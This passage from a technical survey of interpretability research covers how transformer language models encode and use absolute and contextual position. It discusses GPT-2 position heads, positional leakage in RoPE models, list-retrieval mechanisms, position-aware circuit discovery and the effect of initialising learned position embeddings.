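Adler and colleagues checked whether the heads' outputs encode distance to the attended token rather than absolute position. One head mostly attends to the previous token, so a distance code would hardly vary, but its output changes steadily with absolute position. In another head, which attends widely, distance explained 26% of the variation in output and the position embedding explained 66%. Adding distance to the embedding did not improve the prediction.

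#### Position from a fixed vector

The other three heads attend mostly to the start token. Its value vector is the same wherever the current token stands, so the positional information comes from how much attention the head gives it. If a head gave the start token 80% of its attention at position 10 and 60% at position 100, its output would contain 0.8 or 0.6 times the same vector, and a later layer could recover the position from the difference. The position embedding predicts 99.6% of the variation in the start token's share of attention for one of the three heads, and 93.5% and 91.1% for the other two.

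Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same technique in their proof for NoPE models, but in GPT-2 the share changes because the current token's query already contains a position embedding.

The heads write position mostly in new directions, rather than amplifying the position embedding already in the token's vector. Ten directions account for 99.8% of the variation in the original position embeddings, but for only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variation in each head's positional output. Like the original embeddings, this output follows a smooth curve as position increases.

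#### What the model does with it

To see whether GPT-2 uses the second code, Adler and colleagues removed it from the five heads' output and left the original position embeddings in place. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats per token, so the model gave the correct next token about 1.2% less probability on average. Removing the same directions from other heads in the second layer raised the loss by only 0.0003, and removing random directions from the five heads raised it by 0.0011.

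The loss rose most, by 0.028 nats, when the next token was part of a number. It rose by 0.016 nats at the start of a word and barely changed for punctuation. For the later pieces of a word, it fell slightly. Attention changed most in the third layer, so heads there probably read the code.

Researchers therefore know which heads write the positional code, where its information comes from and what shape it has, but not what the third-layer heads compute from it. Adler and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that a separate code lets later heads read position without picking up the token's content.

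The rise in loss shows that GPT-2 uses absolute position, but not that it uses a positional shortcut. GPT-2 has no relative encoding, so it may need absolute positions even for legitimate computations, such as finding the previous token or continuing a numbered list, and removing the positional code would harm those too. Identifying a shortcut would require a case where the positional code leads to a wrong answer because familiar content appears at an unusual position.

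### Traces of absolute position in RoPE models

Adler and colleagues repeated their survey on Gemma-2, which uses RoPE, and found no similar group of early heads. RoPE rotates only the queries and keys, so the value vectors that a head copies contain no positional information in the first layer.

RoPE models have some heads that attend by relative distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* describes heads in Gemma 7B that always attend to the previous token or to the current one, using the fastest-rotating coordinates. These heads apply the same rule at every index, so they don't depend on absolute position.

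Absolute position can still enter a RoPE model in other ways, because its later layers receive vectors that depend on everything before them. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) measured how much of it appears in attention.

#### Measuring the leakage

For each head, Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia passages and fitted two statistical models to the attention logits. The first predicts a logit from the distance between the tokens, with a separate value for every distance. The second also uses the tokens' absolute positions. The leakage (ΔR²) is the extra share of the variation in the logits that the second model explains. If distance alone explained 30% and adding the positions raised this to 32%, the leakage would be 0.02.

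The separate value for each distance matters because RoPE's effect on a logit rises and falls with distance. A straight line would fit this badly, and the absolute positions could then appear to explain variation that actually comes from distance. However, the second model includes the two positions only as linear trends, so the measure would miss, for example, a head that responded to every tenth index.

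The table gives the average leakage over all heads for passages of 256 tokens. The rows differ in the position of the attending token.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| All tokens, causal mask removed | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Tokens 1 to 5 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| Tokens 1 to 5, causal mask removed | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.161 |
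| Tokens 13 to 25 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Tokens 201 to 256 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Leakage is substantial for the first few tokens and small after about the twenty-fifth. Some heads have much more than the average, up to 0.24 in Mistral. In a smaller Llama model, leakage was about the same for random tokens as for natural text, so it does not depend on the content.

#### Two sources

Ruscio and colleagues trace the leakage to two sources. The first is the causal mask. Later tokens can attend to more tokens, so their softmax denominators have more terms. Suppose a head gives the current token a raw weight of 1 and halves the weight with each step back. The raw weights add up to 1 at the first token, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third, approaching 2. The share a token gives itself therefore falls from 100% to 67% to 57%, and soon settles near 50%. The rule depends only on distance,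 but the attention weights reveal the position of the first few tokens.

The other source is the first token. A causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own embedding. Llama and Mistral add the same start token to every prompt, and in both models this vector was identical across eight prompts. Many heads give the first token a large share of their attention, which is called an attention sink. Later tokens therefore all receive some of this fixed vector, in amounts that can vary with their position. Three of GPT-2's position heads also get their information from the start token in this way.

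To separate the sources of leakage, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from the trained models and attributed the leakage that disappeared to the mask. By this measure, the mask accounted for 62% of the leakage for the first five tokens in Llama, 80% in Qwen and 49% in Mistral. Replacing the start token's embedding with a random token's embedding removed 40% of the remaining leakage in Llama.

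The measurements are more reliable than this division. Ruscio and colleagues define leakage by the logits, which a head computes before softmax, so the softmax sum could affect only the logits of later layers, through the attention outputs. Removing the mask also puts the network in a condition it was not trained in. The first token then attends to all the others, so replacing its embedding no longer tests the fixed computation directly. The shares also depend on the method of averaging. In Mistral, the share of leakage that remains without the mask is 12% when calculated from the overall means, but 66% when calculated for each layer and then averaged.

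#### No single head or direction

Attempts to trace the leakage to one part of the network failed. In the smallest Llama model, Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that best predicts position, which reduced leakage by 3%. They then switched off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token. This reduced leakage by 8%, less than the 17% reduction from switching off 52 heads at random.

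The heads that seemed most likely to carry absolute position mattered less than an arbitrary group of the same size. This is consistent with the leakage being spread over the whole network. It also makes the leakage harder to study than GPT-2's position code, which Adler and colleagues could remove from five heads with a measurable effect on the loss.

#### When a trace becomes a shortcut

A trace of absolute position is a shortcut only if the model's behaviour depends on it. Kawata and colleagues showed this dependence in the trigger task, where moving the first trigger made some models copy the wrong token. Zhang and colleagues showed a similar dependence in language models with absolute embeddings, though with artificial inputs. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect the leakage to any effect on behaviour. A later layer might use it, cancel it or be unaffected by it.

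The leakage is also too small in most of a long prompt to support the kind of rule that small models learned. To use the midpoint rule, for example, a model must distinguish index 9 from index 11 and match each with another index. A RoPE model could compute something similar from the number of earlier tokens, but the leakage figures are not evidence that it does.

Dependence on absolute position is harder to test in a RoPE model than in GPT-2, because adding a constant to every position index has no effect on a RoPE model's output. To change a token's absolute position, the experimenter has to put real text in front of it. The model also attends to this extra text, which may change the meaning of the prompt, so a different answer would not necessarily be caused by the new position.

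### Order of mention instead of index

Language models also track positions that the text itself defines, such as "the second name" or "the fourth word". These are contextual positions, like the region labels in the bracket task. An earlier study examined how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Part of the circuit that does this passes on whether that name came first or second. This information still worked when researchers copied it between sentence patterns in which the names had different indices.

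This result led to a small experiment by Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, on whether GPT-2 tracks the number of words as well as the number of tokens. Each prompt had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A simple classifier, called a probe, used the activations after an early layer to predict which of the seven words a token belonged to. The same position can fall in different words in different prompts. For example, the fifth token after the opening ends the second word if the first two words have three and two tokens, but it ends the third word if the first three have one, two and two.

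Even among tokens at the same index, the probe's guesses clustered around the correct word, so the activations contain more than absolute position. The signal was clear for the first few words and much weaker for later ones. Nanda suspects that the model counts from a nearby landmark such as a full stop, which would make each further word harder to distinguish.

Nanda stresses that these results are preliminary. Later words tend to have higher indices, and Nanda didn't correct for this, so the probe probably used absolute position as well. It may also have used the space at the start of a token, which marks a new word. Nanda also didn't show that GPT-2 uses the information.

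#### Three ways to find an item in a list

Experiments on how language models retrieve facts from a prompt give stronger evidence that the models use order of mention. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to link each person to the right food. Earlier work had suggested that models do this by position, first finding that pie is in the second group and then retrieving the name from that group.

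Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on longer lists and found two further mechanisms. They used an interchange test, which copies the last token's activations from one prompt to another just before the model retrieves the answer. In their example, each prompt lists what four people love and then asks about one of them.

| Prompt | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question about |
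|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (activations copied from here) | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |
| Second (activations copied to here) | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |

The model's answer then depends on what the copied activations contain.

| Mechanism | What the activations carry | Answer after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam |
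| Lexical | "the group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "the item pie" | pie |

Without the copying, the answer would be tea, so each mechanism predicts a different word.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive mechanism simply copies the answer. They copied activations from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that didn't contain the word. Copying them at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying them one layer later did. The activations at the earlier layer must therefore contain a pointer to the item, which doesn't work if the item isn't in the list.

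Models need this pointer because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the token for Tim comes before "tea", so it can't store anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a name token that stores information about tea, so it has to locate Tim another way.

#### Why position weakens in the middle

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. The signal was sharp at the ends of the list but spread over several neighbouring groups in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms supplied a more exact answer.

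Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this description into a formula for the model's answer probabilities. The positional part is a bell curve centred on one group, with a width that changes along the list. The other two parts each favour a single group. The formula matched a Gemma model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 scored by giving every group equal probability. Leaving out the positional part lowered the score to about 0.67, so the model uses order of mention together with other information.

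The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The formula describes how the positional signal spreads but doesn't explain why it spreads. In the bracket task, the region labels moved closer together as the number of brackets grew. Similar crowding could blur the signal in the middle of a long list, but it would not explain why the signal becomes sharp again at the end.

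Experiments of this kind can also confound order of mention with token index. When two prompts list short, uniform clauses, the second group has nearly the same index in both, so an activation that carried the index would also lead the model to the second group. The results for names in GPT-2 distinguish order from index because the names had different indices in the two sentence patterns. A similar test for lists would put different amounts of filler before the second group in the two prompts.

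Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same while the prompts grew about tenfold. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt (the "lost in the middle" effect). If so, the errors would come from a blurred signal of contextual position, not from a rule tied to absolute indices.

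## Why one rule per position is hard to read

Golkar and colleagues could summarise their best bracket-counting model in one short formula, but they could not do the same for the best model with absolute embeddings. A likely reason is that a rule that changes from position to position takes far more space to write down than a rule that applies everywhere. The difference depends on how irregular the changes are.

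### The size of the description

The bracket task has four token types: 0, 1 and the two brackets. If a first-layer head attends purely by content, a table of 4 × 4 = 16 logits describes where it attends at every position and input length. If it attends purely by position, the table needs one logit for each pair of positions that the causal mask allows, which is 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 logits for 512 positions.

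| Term of the logit | Entries with 4 token types and 512 positions |
|---|---|
| content-content | 16 |
| content-position | 2,048 |
| position-content | 2,048 |
| position-position | 131,328 |

Doubling the number of positions raises the last figure to 524,800 and leaves the first at 16.

Some researchers measure an explanation's quality by its length. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) starts from the principle that a model can describe data more briefly the more regularity it captures. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies this principle to explanations of neural networks and requires them to stay faithful to the network. It also acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which people don't have. A short formula can be hard to understand, so these table sizes compare only how much there is to explain.

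In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation an explanation of a model can save. They trained 151 one-layer models with learned absolute embeddings to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A proof that treats the model as a black box requires running it on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses the model's structure takes about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, compared with the true accuracy of 99.9%.

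The shorter proof works because the models had learned a simple content rule. The attention logit rises by about 1.2 for each step up in the number attended to, whatever the current token is, and this rule describes nearly all of the 4,096-entry content-content table. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention to zero left the accuracy at 99.9%, so the proof could assume the worst-case order of the numbers without losing much.

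Even shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees, such as 70.2% for one with about 2²¹ operations. The weights deviate slightly from the simple rule in ways that look like noise, and a proof that doesn't examine each deviation has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Irregular preferences among 512 positions would probably cause the same problem on a larger scale, but these models had only four positions, so they aren't a direct test of that.

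### Large tables with short descriptions

The figure of 131,328 is an upper limit, because a head computes these logits from queries and keys with a limited number of coordinates and so can't set them all independently. With 64 coordinates, the full 512 × 512 table has a rank of at most 64, so 64 × (512 + 512 − 64) = 61,440 numbers are enough to specify it. This is less than half of 131,328, but still thousands of times more than 16.

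A low-rank table can still be hard to read. Suppose a head gives each position its own fixed logit, regardless of which position is attending to it. The table then has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero table. But if the 512 values follow no pattern, the only complete description is a list of them.

By contrast, a table that is constant along its diagonals depends only on the distance between two positions. It can contain up to 512 different values, but they often follow a simple pattern, such as "read the previous token". The addition circuits were similarly readable because the same few subtasks recurred at every digit.

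Learned position embeddings often come close to this regular form. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) computed the dot product of every pair of position vectors in several pretrained models. In the newer, more accurate models, these products depended mostly on the distance between the two positions. The pattern was stronger in versions of the language model ALBERT that were trained for longer. The pattern in BERT was less regular beyond position 128, which they attribute to too little training at those positions.

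They then described how position affects each head's attention, using a smooth function of distance with only 15 adjustable numbers. They tested these functions on eight language tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, ALBERT scored 83.8% with its position embeddings, 78.8% without them, and 81.6% with the distance functions instead.

The short description recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap may reflect limited adaptation rather than irregular positional rules, because ALBERT had been pretrained with its original embeddings and only briefly fine-tuned with the new functions. Huang, Yang and colleagues found similar regularity in most heads of their small models that generalised to longer inputs.

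Absolute embeddings therefore allow an irregular table, as the bracket-counting model seems to have learned, but don't require one.

### What irregular positions do to the tools

Interpretability researchers often average a head's attention over many inputs and positions. This works well if the head does the same thing at every position. But suppose a head attends to the nearest bracket when it is at positions 1 to 256, and to the start token when it is at positions 257 to 512. The average shows half its attention on each, which is not what the head does at any position.

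Having a separate rule at each index also makes it harder to generalise from interventions. If blocking a translation-invariant head at index 200 removes the answer, blocking it at index 201 should do the same when the whole pattern moves by one place. With separate rules, a researcher can infer little about index 201 from the result at index 200, and may have to repeat the test at every index.

A circuit is a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues point out that researchers usually find circuits for one input length and one sentence template, so a circuit doesn't directly give an algorithm for other lengths. This is one reason they tried to recover programs instead.

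#### Scoring each position separately

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studied how much automatic methods lose by ignoring position. These methods score the connections, or edges, between a model's components. Edge attribution patching, which the paper extends, takes the difference between an activation on the original prompt and the same activation on an altered prompt, then multiplies it by the gradient of the output. The product estimates how much the output would change if the altered activation were used. The usual procedure then adds up each edge's scores over all positions.

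Adding an edge's scores across positions can hide its importance. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another totals 5, so it looks unimportant. Adding can also exaggerate weak edges. An edge that scores 10 at each of twelve positions totals 120 and ranks above one that scores 100 at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both effects in the smallest GPT-2, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation between positions and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two sets differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data. For the exaggeration of weak edges, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

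Position-aware edge attribution patching keeps a separate score for each edge at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions by changing one query, key or value, recalculating the head's output and estimating the effect on the answer.

Scores for individual positions are easy to combine only if every prompt has the same layout. When layouts differ, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and combine the scores within each span. They call the list of spans a schema. A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt, using hints about which tokens most affect the studied model's answer.

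They tested the method on three tasks, using GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model reads that an event lasted from, for example, 1741 to 17__, and has to fill in the last two digits so that the second year is later than the first. On this task, the position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers about as often as ordinary circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. On the other two tasks, the position-aware circuits were also smaller than ordinary circuits at the same level of agreement with the full model. Schemas written with the hints did about as well as those designed by people.

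Part of this gain comes from how the method defines a circuit. An ordinary circuit includes each chosen edge at every position, even where it does nothing. A position-aware circuit can leave those copies out, so it shows more precisely where the computation happens. But the reader also has to keep track of every edge's position, so fewer edges don't necessarily make the explanation proportionally shorter.

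The gain also doesn't show that these models use a separate rule for each index. An induction head finds tokens by content, but on any one prompt it affects the answer only at a few positions. The spans in a schema are contextual positions, defined by their role in the sentence, and they are useful because those roles have meanings. In the year task, the schema written without hints put all four digits of the start year into one span, and its small circuits were less accurate. The one written with hints separated the first two digits from the last two, as a person had done.

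The indices of a random string have no such roles. A schema's spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to run separate analyses for sentences that mention the receiver first and sentences that mention the receiver second. The method would produce two circuits even if GPT-2 uses one mechanism for both orders.

### Content-based models can mislead too

A model can be hard to read for reasons other than an irregular use of position. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied strings of correctly nested brackets. After `[ ( )`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`. A person would solve this by finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier work had reported attention heads that seemed to do the same.

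Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings with two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not show the expected attention pattern. The patterns also varied between models that differed only in their random starting weights.

To measure how much attention patterns vary between models, researchers gave 40 trained models the same string of 16 brackets and summed the squared differences between each pair of patterns. The average was 2.20 for models with a position encoding and 2.27 for models without one, so removing the encoding did not make the patterns more consistent. Random patterns would give 2.85.

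The theory explains why so many patterns can work. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer adds up information from all of them. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so its two contributions should cancel. If they left any remainder, inserting the same pair enough times would outweigh everything else in the sum, and the model could no longer identify which bracket to close.

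Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, including a uniform one. With uniform attention, the sum contains only the start token and the opening brackets that have no partner yet, and the feed-forward network can pick out the deepest of them. Wen and colleagues prove that this works for strings of any length without position embeddings. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, the model reached more than 99% accuracy. A researcher looking only at its attention would see no sign that it was tracking brackets.

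The trained models did not generalise well to strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so some of the variation may come from imperfect solutions. Models whose matched pairs cancelled more completely did better on these strings, and a training penalty for incomplete cancellation improved accuracy further. The best predictor of good generalisation was therefore a relation between several parts of the model, which a plot of one head doesn't show.

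Wen and colleagues also tried a first layer whose output depends only on each bracket's type and depth. With one such design, the variation between trained models fell to 0.24. They suggest that the restriction narrows the range of solutions training can reach. Other designs and learning rates still produced different patterns, so restricting the first layer this way doesn't guarantee the expected pattern in the second.

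These results weaken any argument based on attention plots, including the contrast between the plots of the bracket-counting models. But content-based models can still be readable. Decompilation, which checks the behaviour of the whole model, recovered short programs for several bracket languages of this kind.

### Heads that attend in one way

If position and content both affect a head's attention, an explanation of the head has to cover their combinations. Heads that use only one should be easier to describe. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) followed how such heads develop during training. They used a 12-layer model with RoPE and one head per layer, and trained it separately on two tasks that require a chain of up to four steps.

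In the number task, each number tells the model how many places to go back. In the shortened example

`K D M A 2 5 1`

the last token leads one place back to the 5, which leads five places back to K, the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair, and its second character names the first character of an earlier pair:

`C2 A7 B4 GA EB DG`

Here DG leads to GA, which leads to A7, the answer. The real inputs had 17 tokens.

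#### Measuring how a head attends

The researchers score how positional or symbolic (content-based) a head is by swapping two earlier tokens and comparing the head's attention to those two positions before and after the swap.

For example, suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one position and 0.1 to another. If these weights don't change after the swap, the positional score for this swap, which is the cosine similarity between the old and new pairs of weights, is 1. The symbolic score compares the new weights with the reversed pair, 0.1 and 0.8, and is about 0.25. If the weights do change places, the positional score is about 0.25 and the symbolic score is 1. The full scores average over many swaps, and a swap counts for more when its two positions receive very different amounts of attention.

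A head that spreads its attention evenly scores high on both measures. Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure when one score is high and the other low.

#### Pure heads and accuracy

At the start of training, both scores were high because attention was nearly even. Accuracy on each task reached its maximum only when the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to follow the steps and symbolic heads to carry the answer to the last layer.

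The order of learning fits this account. On the number task, the model first solved problems with one step, then those with two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. On the letter task, it learned problems of all four lengths almost together, when the last symbolic head it needed formed in layer 11.

The match in timing doesn't prove that purity causes success, because both could result from the model learning the right algorithm. Still, the pure heads were readable. Urrutia and colleagues could describe the positional ones with a single rule that applies in the same way at every index: at a number, look that many places back and copy the token if it is a letter.

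A good head doesn't have to be purely positional or purely symbolic. In earlier work, Urrutia and colleagues defined a task where a symbol occurs more than once and the model has to return the number attached to its last occurrence. They proved that a simple one-layer model can't solve this task with a head of either pure type. A head with two rotation speeds can solve it with a short mixed rule, using one speed to match the symbol and the other to favour the later occurrence.

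#### Longer inputs

The two tasks also differed on inputs lengthened with tokens at the front that the model could ignore. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to length 850, about 50 times the training length, but on the number task the model barely generalised to longer inputs.

They attribute the difference to how far the correct token's logit can exceed the next highest. For a positional head with a single rotation speed, they prove that this margin is at most 2π²/n² at length n, a bound that falls from 0.07 at length 17 to 0.002 at length 100. Their bound for the symbolic head falls only from 0.26 to 0.13 with the settings they chose.

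The theory is only a rough guide to the trained models, which have many rotation speeds. With the same settings, the limit for the symbolic head reaches zero near length 291, but the trained model was still accurate at length 850.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of the tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off. At length 100, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. The small models showed the same pattern, but we can't tell from the scores which kinds of head the large models used.

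### Where the position vectors start

Learned position embeddings can end up orderly or disorderly depending on their starting values, even when the architecture and training data are the same. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues showed this in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024), using a puzzle similar to Sudoku. Each puzzle is a 4 × 4 grid where no row or column may contain the same shape twice, and the model has to work out the shape in a marked cell. The model receives the grid as a sequence of 16 tokens, so it has to learn from the puzzles which positions share a row or a column.

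Ito and colleagues drew the starting position vectors from a normal distribution and varied only its standard deviation. All the models fitted the training puzzles, but their accuracy on new puzzles differed widely.

| Position vectors | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Learned, starting deviation 0.2 | 96% |
| Learned, starting deviation 1 (the default) | 89% |
| Learned, starting deviation 2 | 38% |
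| Fixed, calculated from row and column | 98% |
| Fixed, sinusoidal, calculated from place in the sequence | 78% |

They then compared the learned vectors with the fixed ones calculated from row and column. Because the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, they rotated each learned set to match the fixed set as closely as possible before measuring the distance between them. Small starting values gave the closest match. Across the different starting values, smaller distances went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.98.

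This agrees with theoretical work on simpler networks. A network with large random starting weights can fit its training data while keeping much of its initial random structure. With small starting weights, there is little random structure to keep, so the network's final structure comes mostly from the task. In practice, the starting weights can be too small. Accuracy dropped slightly when their starting standard deviation was 0.1, which Ito and colleagues traced to the Adam optimiser.

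A similar effect appeared in models trained to predict missing activity in recordings of the human brain, where each token stood for one of 360 brain regions. When the position vectors started with small values, regions in the same functional network ended up with similar vectors, although the order of the tokens did not reveal those networks. The models with small starting values also made the most accurate predictions.

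In this study, "interpretable" means only that the vectors match a layout researchers already knew, not that the algorithm is fully explained. The inputs also had a fixed size, so the results don't show whether small starting values help with longer sequences. They do show that learned absolute embeddings can produce either an orderly or a disorderly solution, even when the models fit the training data equally well. Small starting vectors would also be easy to try on the bracket-counting task, where they would leave fewer random biases toward particular indices for training to remove.
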